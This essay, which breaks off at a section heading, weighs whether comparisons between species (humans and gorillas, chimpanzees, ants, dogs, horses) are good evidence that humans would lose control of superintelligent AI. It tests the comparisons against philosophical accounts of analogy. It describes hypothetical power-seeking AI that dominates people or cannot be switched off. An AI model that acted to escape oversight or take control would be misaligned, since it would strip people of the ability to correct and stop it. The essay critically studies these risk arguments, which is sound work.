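# Cross-species analogies as evidence about superintelligence

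## What the species comparisons claim

Humans decide what happens to most of the other large animals on Earth, and the usual explanation is that humans are smarter. Philosophers, computer scientists and technology executives have used this species comparison to argue that if people built machines that were smarter than humans by as much as humans are smarter than gorillas, people might end up in a position like the gorillas'. How much should this argument change anyone's mind about whether humans could oversee AI far more capable than themselves?

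Three terms in that question need defining. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in almost the same sense. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch quotes a definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, uses a stricter definition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reserves the term for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This definition already includes military superiority, which would put a system most of the way to being in charge. Anyone who uses it therefore has less to prove about the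 loss of control, but more to prove about whether such a system will exist.

Oversight is people's ability to understand, judge, correct and stop what an AI system does. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, they may be able to switch off a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. The capability gap is how much more able one party is than another at the tasks in question. It can be wide at chess and narrow at persuasion.

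### The comparisons and their authors

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. He credits those brains for human dominance, meaning the power to decide what happens to other species. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, he writes, and humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. He adds that humans have an advantage gorillas never had, because "we get to make the first move". This leads to his main question, whether people could build the first superintelligence so that things go well afterwards.

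A year later, Bostrom used chimpanzees in a talk to challenge a narrower belief, that people could always switch off a dangerous machine. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes him asking "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than humans are.

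Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the comparison "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, he defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. He openly appeals to the "queasy feeling" that people get at the thought of something smarter than themselves. He uses the story to present a problem for AI researchers to solve and makes no forecast from it.

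The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more careful version of the argument, which he called the "second species" argument, in his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) He argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AI systems will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of tasks that maintain this control, and if those systems do not want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful" species. This version hardly mentions other animals. It relies on which tasks give humans control, and on a condition about the AI's goals. According to the report's conclusion, the systems would have to be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, and those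 goals would have to conflict with what people want. Ngo thinks both are likely by default. He argues for them from how developers train AI, and the history of gorillas would not be evidence for either.

AI Impacts lays out a blunter version in numbered steps. It argues that humans dominate other animals primarily because of superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future, which will then lose most of its value. The final step is that AI will be that species. This version relies almost entirely on the animal comparison, because the middle step turns what happened between humans and other species into a rule for any abler newcomer. It also omits Ngo's condition about obedience.

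The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith both uses and criticizes the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In his version, humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and intelligence explains this better than physical strength does. Just as chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans, humans should therefore be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and people can dispute whether intelligence best explains it. The difference he gives most weight is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI.

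He thinks some worry about "playing with fire" remains after all this, but he does not use the chimpanzee comparison to support a probability. He first estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to above 10% in 2022. He bases the estimate on six premises about feasibility, incentives, alignment and power, none of which involves animals.

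Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarises a lecture in which the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris compared how superintelligent machines might treat people to how people treat ants. People do not hate ants and mostly do not go out of their way to harm them, but they destroy ants without a qualm when the ants are in the way of something they want, such as a new building. Harris used the comparison to counter the film image of malicious robots, arguing that a sufficiently competent machine could do great damage without ill will if its goals diverged slightly from ours. He also wanted to rouse his listeners, because he thinks most people do not have an appropriate emotional response to the danger.

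Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, has often drawn comparisons with apes. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports an older interview in which he said that once humans became far more intelligent than the other primates, they drove them into "a very small habitat". The Taiwanese weekly 理財周刊's *馬斯克描繪10年後無勞動時代* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* in July 2026 that if the gap between AI and humans is much larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge.

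Musk went further in a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026 and released on 20 October as the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) announced the premiere three days earlier. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, Musk supposed that the total of digital intelligence might reach a million times that of biological intelligence, and said it was hard to imagine humans still controlling such a system. He argued that humans could hardly expect obedience from something so much cleverer than they are, since chimpanzees cannot command humans. He added that the AI might have little interest in ruling anyone, much as people do not usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees. Because he thought orders would fail, he proposed that developers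 make AI truth-seeking and curious, so that it would prefer a world in which humans go on developing.

A longer Chinese edition of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), places the chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where humans mark the boundary and then leave them to breed and live their lives. Musk means this as the milder prospect, but whoever marks the boundary still has dominance, in that they decide what happens to the animals inside. In December he again compared humanity to a tribe of chimpanzees, on a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that on the podcast he also called humans civilisation's most dependable safety net, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not.

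Harris's ants die under a building. In one interview Musk's primates lose most of their habitat, and in another they live undisturbed. The gap in ability is enormous in every case but the outcomes differ, so knowing which party is abler does not settle how it will treat the other.

### Three conclusions

People use these comparisons to support three conclusions that need different kinds of evidence. One, the possibility claim, is that minds far abler than human minds can exist. Animals lend this a little support, since ability varies greatly between species and nothing obvious requires the range to stop at humans. Carlsmith includes this variation among his reasons, but he puts more weight on the physical limits of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and depends on neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second. MIRI likewise argues mostly from hardware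 and from the record of AI itself. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played it better than any human after three days. Speed is not the same as ability, and Go is only one game, but this evidence is about machines, and a reader could accept the possibility claim because of it without considering other species.

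The dominance claim is that the more capable party ends up in charge. The animal comparisons are used mainly to support this claim, since Bostrom's gorillas, Russell's gorillas and the second species argument all concern who decides whose future. The claim depends on the explanation of how humans came to dominate, so Carlsmith's mice are a difficult case for it.

The oversight claim is that the less able party cannot understand or correct the more able one. Bostrom's example of chimpanzees at the off switch illustrates this claim. This lack of oversight often accompanies dominance, but either can occur without the other. For example, a prisoner may understand the jailer and still be locked up, while a patient who cannot follow the surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation.

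Musk's remarks to Isaacson move quickly from the possibility claim to the oversight claim, skipping dominance, since he doubts that the machines would care to rule. He first supposes a million times as much digital intelligence as biological. This is a loose version of the possibility claim, because a million times as much thinking spread over many machines is not the same as a single mind a million times abler. He then treats the quantity as a gap between minds, like the one between humans and chimpanzees. He observes, correctly, that chimpanzees cannot give humans orders, and concludes that humans could not make the AI obey. But chimpanzees did not design humans, choose what they would learn, or test them before release, and people do all of these things with AI systems. Musk needed to show that people with those advantages would still fail as chimpanzees do, and a listener who has just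 accepted the size of the gap may not notice that he skipped this step.

The word "control" makes the step easier to miss because it has two senses. Humans control the gorillas' future in the sense that they decide it, whereas a driver controls a car by making it go where the driver wants. Humans could largely decide what happens to gorillas without being able to direct their behaviour much. Transpolitica, a futurist organisation, treats "the gorilla problem" as another name for the AI control problem, and so conflates who holds power over whom with whether people can direct and correct a particular system.

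### A separate argument from evolution

Another argument from biology likens the training of AI to evolution. It is easily confused with a species comparison because humans stand in for the AI in both. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet humans pursue many other goals. Training might similarly produce AI with goals that its developers never intended. This argument concerns where goals come from, so its strength does not depend on what happened between humans and other apes.

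Carlsmith separates the comparison between species from the comparison between evolution and machine learning. He objects to the first that people can steer how AI is made, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. He adds in a note that analogies between evolution and machine learning are "somewhat sobering" about whether people will steer well enough. Russell's version blurs the two comparisons slightly, because his ancestral gorillas both accidentally produced humans and lost out to them.

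### Two ways to use a comparison

A species comparison can be an intuition pump, which is a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel plausible or brings out what the listener already believes. It can also be a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes help estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case.

In the first essay of a 2024 series on AI and otherness, Carlsmith reduces the second species argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He repeats that the logic is very far from airtight, but says he likes the intuition pump and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. Estimating a probability from the same species comparisons would require deciding which pairs of species to count, including whether to count chimpanzees and mice.

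## How an analogy can count as evidence

The step from gorillas to AI is an argument by analogy, whether someone uses the gorillas as an intuition pump or as one case in a reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments. A source system resembles a target system in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature or a similar one. In the gorilla argument, the source is humans and gorillas, the target is AI and humans, and the further feature is that the more capable party decides what happens to the other. The conclusion can be false even if every premise is true, and nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones.

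### Hesse's table

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogical arguments in a table with one column for each system. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets, using columns for Earth and Mars. Both planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth has life, so perhaps Mars does too. The horizontal relations are the similarities and differences across each row. The vertical relations are between features in the same column and are usually causal, such as any connection on Earth between having a moon and having life.

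The economist John Maynard Keynes had already named the kinds of row in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, calls it the unknown analogy, which is perhaps the clearer name. The feature that the argument tries to carry across is the hypothetical analogy. For the gorilla argument, the table might look like this:

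| | Source: humans and gorillas | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Humans far exceed gorillas at nearly every cognitive task that matters | Superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly every cognitive task that matters |
| Positive analogy | Humans use land that gorillas live on | AI systems use land and energy that people also use |
| Negative analogy | Gorillas had no say in how humans came about | People choose how to train AI systems and can test them before release |
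| Negative analogy | Humans evolved by natural selection | Companies build AI systems |
| Neutral analogy | Humans want things that cost gorillas their habitat | A superintelligence may or may not want things that harm people |
| Hypothetical analogy | Humans decide what happens to gorillas | AI would decide what happens to humans |

Humans appear in both columns, as the stronger party on the left and the weaker one on the right. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the right-hand entry in the first row is true only by definition. The most important similarity is therefore a supposition, and the argument can at best show what would happen if such an AI existed.

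Counting the rows is not a reliable way to measure the strength of an analogy, because nobody can say what counts as one property, and whoever presents the analogy chooses the rows. John Stuart Mill came close to this method when he suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 chance that they agree in the next. But an advocate of the gorilla argument could split the first row into memory, planning, language and arithmetic, and gain three similarities without learning anything. A critic could add that AI has no body, no childhood and no hunger. Many similarities are also irrelevant. Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, works logically just like "is congruent with", applied to lines, yet the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

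Hesse therefore gave more weight to the columns. She required these vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. The causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those twelve similarities and the attraction to points. But Hesse's emphasis on causes suits the gorilla argument, which depends heavily on why humans ended up in charge.

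### Bartha's test

The philosopher Paul Bartha kept Hesse's emphasis but loosened her conditions. His test has two steps. The first is to state how the known similarities are connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument infers in the target. Bartha calls this connection the prior association, and it may be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. The second is to check whether the target lacks anything that the connection depends on. A disanalogy is any difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and it is critical if the target lacks something the connection depends on.

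In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran applies the test to the argument about Mars. Life on Earth depends on an atmosphere and liquid water, so the argument weakened badly when astronomers found that Mars lacked them. It grew stronger again when they learned that Mars had both several billion years ago. Mars's cold turned out to matter little, since microbes live in Antarctic ice and rock. But if life on Earth began in tide pools, Mars may have a critical difference, because its moons are too small to raise tides.

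An argument can pass this test easily. Easwaran notes that a single shared critical feature is enough, provided nobody knows of a critical feature the target lacks. Bartha defends this low standard with the example of someone buying a used car. Suppose the buyer is still considering one car. A second car shares some of the features the buyer cares about, and the buyer knows of no relevant difference between the two. The buyer then has a reason to keep considering the second car too, which is much weaker than a reason to buy it.

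The gorilla argument runs into trouble at the first step, because people seldom spell out the connection. "The more intelligent species dominates" will not do, given Carlsmith's example of the chimpanzees and the mice. A more careful version might have three parts. Humans could plan, cooperate in large numbers and build on one another's inventions. They wanted land where gorillas lived. And gorillas could neither stop them nor influence what they wanted. (Why humans actually came to dominate is a disputed question of its own.)

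Stated this way, the connection can be checked. A superintelligence would match the first part more or less by definition, but nobody knows whether it would match the second. The two cases plainly differ on the third, because people train AI systems and can test and alter them.

This difference is critical if the gorillas' lack of influence was part of the reason they lost. It probably was, because gorillas that could have bred early humans to dislike forests would be better off today. But people influence AI imperfectly, and a defender of the argument can reply that imperfect influence over something much abler may not help much. The difference therefore does not refute the argument, but the gorilla case cannot settle how much such influence helps, because gorillas had none.

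The reasoning above applies to the dominance claim. For the oversight claim, the argument would have to connect the gap in ability to the gorillas' failure to understand or correct what humans do, and it would have to pass the test again.

### Three grades of support

In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha distinguishes three grades of support that an analogy can give. Let H be a hypothesis about the target and E a new observation. H is plausible if its probability before E is too large to neglect. E gives incremental confirmation if it raises the probability of H, and strong confirmation if the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold. In practice, the grade depends mostly on how much people know about the covering generalization, a rule that would hold in both source and target and so justify applying a conclusion about the source to the target.

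Bartha illustrates mere plausibility with an idea from nineteenth-century physics. Hydrogen gives off visible light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Around 1870 the physicist George Stokes suggested that something in hydrogen might vibrate like a string or a tuning fork. A string sounds at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency, so if he was right, the frequencies of the lines should stand in simple ratios. In 1871 another physicist, Stoney, found some that fitted, but his ratios involved the numbers 20, 27 and 32, which are not simple, and many of the expected lines were missing. Quantum theory later provided the right explanation. Stokes had only a hunch that one rule might cover both strings and atoms, but the idea was still worth testing.

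Mouse models of disease are his example of the middle grade. In spinal muscular atrophy, the nerve cells that drive the muscles gradually die. Mutations in a gene called SMN1 cause the disease in humans, and patients with more of a working backup gene, SMN2, lose cells more slowly. Mice have only one gene of this kind. A mouse with at least one normal copy stays healthy and a mouse with none dies in the womb, so no mouse gets the disease naturally. Researchers therefore deleted one copy and altered the other to resemble human SMN2. These mice develop the disease, and work on them has helped produce treatments for people.

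The researchers began with the broad rule that mice and humans share most of their genetic machinery (99% of human genes have a counterpart in mice). They then engineered the mouse, which narrowed this to a specific rule about one gene. Bartha thinks results from such mice arguably raise the probability of hypotheses about the human disease.

The top grade belongs to the model ships of William Froude, a Victorian engineer. Shipbuilders had tested models before him, but their predictions were unreliable. Froude found that the important quantity was F = v/√(gl), where v is the ship's speed, l is its hull length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a model and a ship have the same F, the resistance each meets from making waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of its length. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship has to travel at a fifth of the ship's speed to have the same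 F, and the ship will then meet 25³, or 15,625, times as much of this resistance. The engineer knows before the test that this rule covers both vessels, so a measurement in a tank gives a reliable figure for the ship.

Bartha finds that analogies tend to give stronger support when they predict something about the target, as Froude's did, than when they try to explain something already observed in it, as Stokes's did. The gorilla argument makes a prediction, as Froude's did, but the rule behind it is closer to Stokes's hunch.

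### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that tests like Bartha's are a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that an analogy's strength depends only on the particular facts that connect the two cases, not on the form of the argument. He lists analogies that looked good but failed. Dark areas on the moon resemble seas but hold no water. Whales resemble fish but have no gills. Light travels in waves, as sound does, but turned out not to need a medium.

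Norton contrasts these with Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow, and join up with it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the plains do in the same way, so he concluded that the moon has mountains, and he calculated that the highest rose about four miles. In Norton's view, the inference was sound because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies, and the resemblance to Earth itself mattered little. Galileo could equally have thought of a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. Norton calls such a shared fact the "fact of analogy". Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, interprets it as a covering generalization, broad enough to include both cases but still fairly local.

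Anyone who doubts an analogy should therefore investigate the fact behind it. Engineers have done this with the Reynolds analogy, which they use to estimate how fast a fluid loses heat to the walls of a tube from how much friction slows it. They have found by measurement that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow. If a rule connects intelligence with dominance, it may have similar limits, and the chimpanzees and mice suggest that it does.

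Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula for good analogies. But he replies that Norton's account fits only cases like Galileo's, in which people already have independent support for the rule. In other cases, they are still hoping to find the rule. For example, the three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at a point, and a mathematician might guess from this that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. She does not yet have a theorem that covers both, and if she did, she would not need to reason from the triangle. On Norton's account, nothing justifies her guess or Stokes's, although both were reasonable to pursue.

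Bartha seems right about how people arrive at hypotheses worth testing. But the disagreement matters less to someone who wants to know how likely a loss of control is, since on either account real confidence requires a well-supported rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, about a similar form of argument in Aristotle, that people no longer need the source case once they have the general rule. If we had a sound account of when more capable agents take control, we could apply it to AI directly, without the comparison to gorillas.

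### When nobody can observe the target

Nobody can yet check a claim about superintelligence against a superintelligence, whereas Galileo could look at the moon and drug researchers can eventually run trials on people. Physicists have a similar problem with black holes, and philosophers disagree about whether experiments on other systems can help.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, the radiation would be about a hundred million times colder than the cosmic microwave background. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) explains that this makes a direct test practically impossible. But in 1981 William Unruh showed that sound in certain moving fluids obeys equations of the same form as those in Hawking's calculation. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, no sound can escape upstream,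 much as no light can escape from a black hole, and the equations imply that these "dumb holes" should faintly radiate sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported evidence of this radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that can behave like a fluid.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) argue in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* that his result can make it more probable that real black holes radiate. They accept that matching equations are not enough. For someone who sees no deeper link between fluids and black holes, the laboratory result does not change the probability. The link they propose is an assumption shared by the calculations for fluids and black holes. Each calculation involves extremely high frequencies at which the theory behind it no longer applies, and can be trusted only if whatever happens at those frequencies makes no significant difference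 to the radiation. A success in the laboratory makes this general assumption more probable, which makes Hawking's calculation more credible.

In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019) explain the same reasoning using the example of a drug for a viral disease. If treated rats recover, this supports a hypothesis about how their immune systems work, which in turn supports the idea of a structure that rats and humans share. That makes it more probable that the drug will work in humans.

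Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the argument assumes what it sets out to show. Experiments on fluids can confirm that anything Hawking's model accurately describes will radiate, but not that the model accurately describes real black holes. Nobody has tested whether it does, which is why physicists turned to fluids.

Bartha shares some of this worry and illustrates it with coins in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*. Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a heads-biased coin in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a tails-biased coin in each. They take one box away, open the other and toss the coin inside, which lands heads. The result is evidence about the coin in the missing box only because the set-up guarantees that the two coins have the same bias. Bartha argues that Dardashti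 and colleagues built a similar guarantee into their model. He is hopeful that physicists may yet justify it, from general theory or from what they can observe of black holes.

### The likelihood ratio

A numerical example shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the link between the boxes. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the first toss is fair and each biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. The chance of seeing heads is 0.8 if the missing coin favours heads, because the other coin then does too, and 0.2 if the missing coin favours tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the probability that the missing coin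 favours heads rises from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the same toss decided both boxes, and that otherwise a separate fair toss decided the missing one. The chance of seeing heads is 0.65 if the missing coin favours heads and 0.35 if it favours tails. The ratio drops to about 1.9, and the probability rises only to 65%. If there is no link, the ratio is 1 and the toss is no evidence about the missing coin.

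Opening more boxes would not remove the doubt, because even a thousand boxes decided by the first toss could only show how that toss landed. The probability for the missing coin would never go above 75%. Dardashti and colleagues find the same pattern for black holes, where each new kind of laboratory system adds some support but the total levels off short of certainty. The support from more pairs of species would be limited in a similar way as long as people doubt that AI will follow the pattern of animals.

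Another weakness of the gorilla argument is that everyone already knew that humans dominate gorillas, whereas Steinhauer's experiment produced new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on the standard account of how evidence changes probabilities, a fact already in someone's background knowledge cannot again raise the probability they assign to a hypothesis. An analogy can still help people choose a starting probability for a new idea, or lead them to reconsider a fact they had neglected. But someone who had already taken the gorillas fully into account has no reason to change their probability when they hear about them again.

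### What the gorilla argument would need

The gorilla argument is plausible only if it states a connection that the example of the mice doesn't refute, and if there is no known critical difference between the two cases. The version about planning, conflicting wants and lack of influence arguably meets these conditions, since nobody has shown that people will have enough influence over AI. Plausibility is a good reason to study how people could keep control, but it doesn't help decide whether the chance of losing it is 1% or 50%.

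Incremental confirmation would require a rule that covers both animals and AI and has support independent of the analogy. The rule might be that agents who plan and cooperate better usually end up controlling what others need, even when those others made them. It would also require showing that AI systems meet the rule's conditions, including having goals that conflict with what people want, and finding evidence that has not already been counted. Researchers could get such evidence by making the source more like the target, as with the engineered mice. For example, they could have less able overseers train, test and try to control a more able AI system. The results would bear on superintelligence much more directly than facts about gorillas do.

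Strong confirmation would require an equivalent of Froude's law for control, in which a few measurable quantities together determine which party is in charge. These might be the size of the capability gap and how well the weaker party can inspect and alter the stronger one. It would also require good reason to think that the law still holds at gaps larger than any yet observed. Nobody has such a law. Even with one, gorillas would be a poor scale model, because they could not inspect or alter humans at all.

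## Species comparisons as intuition pumps

A comparison can be too weak to confirm anything and still change how people think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for stories that do this, in a 1980 reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle had imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His replies look fluent, but he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program would not understand anything either. Dennett thought this was a story rather than a proper argument. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he admits that he first used the term as a criticism. He also says that the most influential philosophy, such as Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature, has always consisted of vivid stories that are "technically full of holes". He thinks such stories are fine if people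 use them correctly.

Dennett took his method for checking intuition pumps from Douglas Hofstadter, who advised treating a thought experiment as a machine and turning all its knobs. If small changes to the story make the intuition disappear, it probably came from the details. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett calls stories that fail this test "boom crutches", because they backfire. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects Dennett's remarks, lists five knobs that he and Hofstadter found on the Chinese Room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, who works inside it and how fast they work. Dennett later added a sixth, the level of description. Readers who consider the whole system and how much processing a real conversation would take may no longer find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Hofstadter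 also noticed that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" leads readers to imagine software that is far too small.

Some intuition pumps support the same conclusion when their details change. Dennett asks how much a small child who says that her daddy is a doctor has to know about doctors before she really believes it. Understanding seems to come in degrees, and that conclusion stays the same if the father is an actuary or the speaker is an adult.

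### Turning the knobs on the gorilla

The easiest knob to turn on Bostrom's gorilla comparison is the choice of animal.

Replacing the gorilla with an ant makes the gap in ability far wider, so this version should be the most alarming if the gap produces the intuition. Yet humans have less control over ants as a group than over gorillas. The builders in Harris's example can destroy the nests on their site, but nobody could rid the world of ants. Gorillas are vulnerable partly because there are few of them, they breed slowly, and they need forests that people also want. So some of the force of the original story comes from facts about gorillas other than their intelligence. Humans are numerous and widespread like ants, but they also breed slowly and need a lot of land, like gorillas.

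The intelligence gap between humans and dogs is about as wide as the gap between humans and gorillas, but the dog comparison loses most of the dread. Many dogs live comfortably with people who love them, even though they are under more human control than wild gorillas are. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) point out that humans bred dogs, sheep and horses to suit their own needs and control animals' surroundings, reproduction and the terms of their death. The unease therefore seems to depend more on how the animals fare than on who is in charge. A reader who would hate to live as a well-kept dog objects to dominance itself, which is harder to notice in the gorilla comparison because gorillas also lose their habitat. Bouneffouf and colleagues count being "domesticated" by AI, for example through manipulation of what people want, as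 a risk in its own right.

For thousands of years people fed and bred horses in large numbers because they needed the horses' work. In the twentieth century cars and tractors took over that work, and the number of horses in industrial countries fell steeply, even though the gap in intelligence between horses and humans had not changed. The horse version of the analogy therefore replaces the fear of a hostile superior with the fear of no longer being needed. It suggests that AI systems might treat people well while they depend on people to run the power stations, but differently once they no longer do.

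Gut parasites prompt the opposite intuition. Humans are far more intelligent than tapeworms and want to be rid of them, yet intestinal worms live in hundreds of millions of people. For most of history, people could do little about them. Now the right drug kills many kinds of worm in a single dose, so a defender of the gorilla argument can reply that the worms survive only where people lack knowledge or medicine, and that a superintelligence would soon have both. That may be right, but the argument now depends on specific knowledge and tools, and the defender has to explain how the AI would get them.

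Another way to vary a species comparison is to make it about an individual. In his essay on meeting other minds, Carlsmith retells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear mace or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith tells the story as a warning against assuming that a strange mind returns one's affection, but it also shows that a more intelligent animal can lose to a less intelligent one. Humans as a species have power over bears, but one unarmed human in a bear's territory may have none, and a single AI system without tools or allies might be in a similar position.

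This test weakens the dominance claim, because the outcome changes with the animal even though the gap stays wide. It supports the oversight claim more. Gorillas, ants, dogs, horses and tapeworms all fail to understand what humans are doing, and none can correct it except in trivial ways, such as a dog's begging. But no animal built humans, so changing the animal cannot show how much it matters that people build AI.

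### What a pump can legitimately do

Dennett writes that a well-made intuition pump can be valuable either by producing a reliable intuition that keeps people from a tempting mistake, or by producing a doubtful one that makes them look for what is wrong with the story.

The gorilla story can do the first if the mistake is a sweeping one. If someone believes that humans will always be in charge because they were here first, this single case refutes the rule, since the ancestors of gorillas were here before humans. Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, a review of Dennett's 2013 book, complains that the word "intuition" makes thought experiments sound like hunches, when they often appeal to conceptual truths and to consistency. The complaint is fair here, because no hunch is needed to see from the story that newcomers can take over from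 those who were there before them. The story doesn't show how often this happens.

Comparing species can also make an abstract gap in intelligence easier to picture. Given only a definition of superintelligence, many people will imagine a very clever professor. The gap between a chimpanzee and a human is different in kind, because a chimpanzee cannot even begin to learn algebra.

Some philosophers use animals to define their terms. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses these levels to argue that AI+ would soon design AI++. The mouse only indicates the size of the gap, so the definition doesn't imply that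 such a machine will exist or that it would treat people as people treat mice.

Even so, the definition assumes a good deal. Chalmers says openly that his argument requires intelligence to be something that can be compared between systems, and for simplicity he supposes a measure that gives every system a value. But a ranking is not enough for "as far beyond", which also needs a way to compare distances. Let m, h and s be the scores of the mouse, the most intelligent human and the machine. If distance means difference, the machine qualifies when s − h ≥ h − m, and if it means ratio, when s/h ≥ h/m. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human 100. On the first reading the machine needs a score of 199, and on the second it needs 10,000. Two people could accept the definition and have very different machines in mind. (Whether any such measure exists is a separate problem.)

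Bostrom uses animals to explain quality superintelligence, one of his three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster, and a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* paraphrases his definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". That definition doesn't explain much without an account of what a difference in quality would be like. Bostrom compares it to the difference between other animals and humans, or between people with and without a particular cognitive ability.

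The comparison is useful here because it conveys an idea that speed and numbers cannot. A mouse that thought a million times faster would presumably still not prove a theorem. Bostrom's view would still partly support Musk's move from the quantity of digital intelligence to a comparison with chimpanzees, because Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

### Humans in the service of ants

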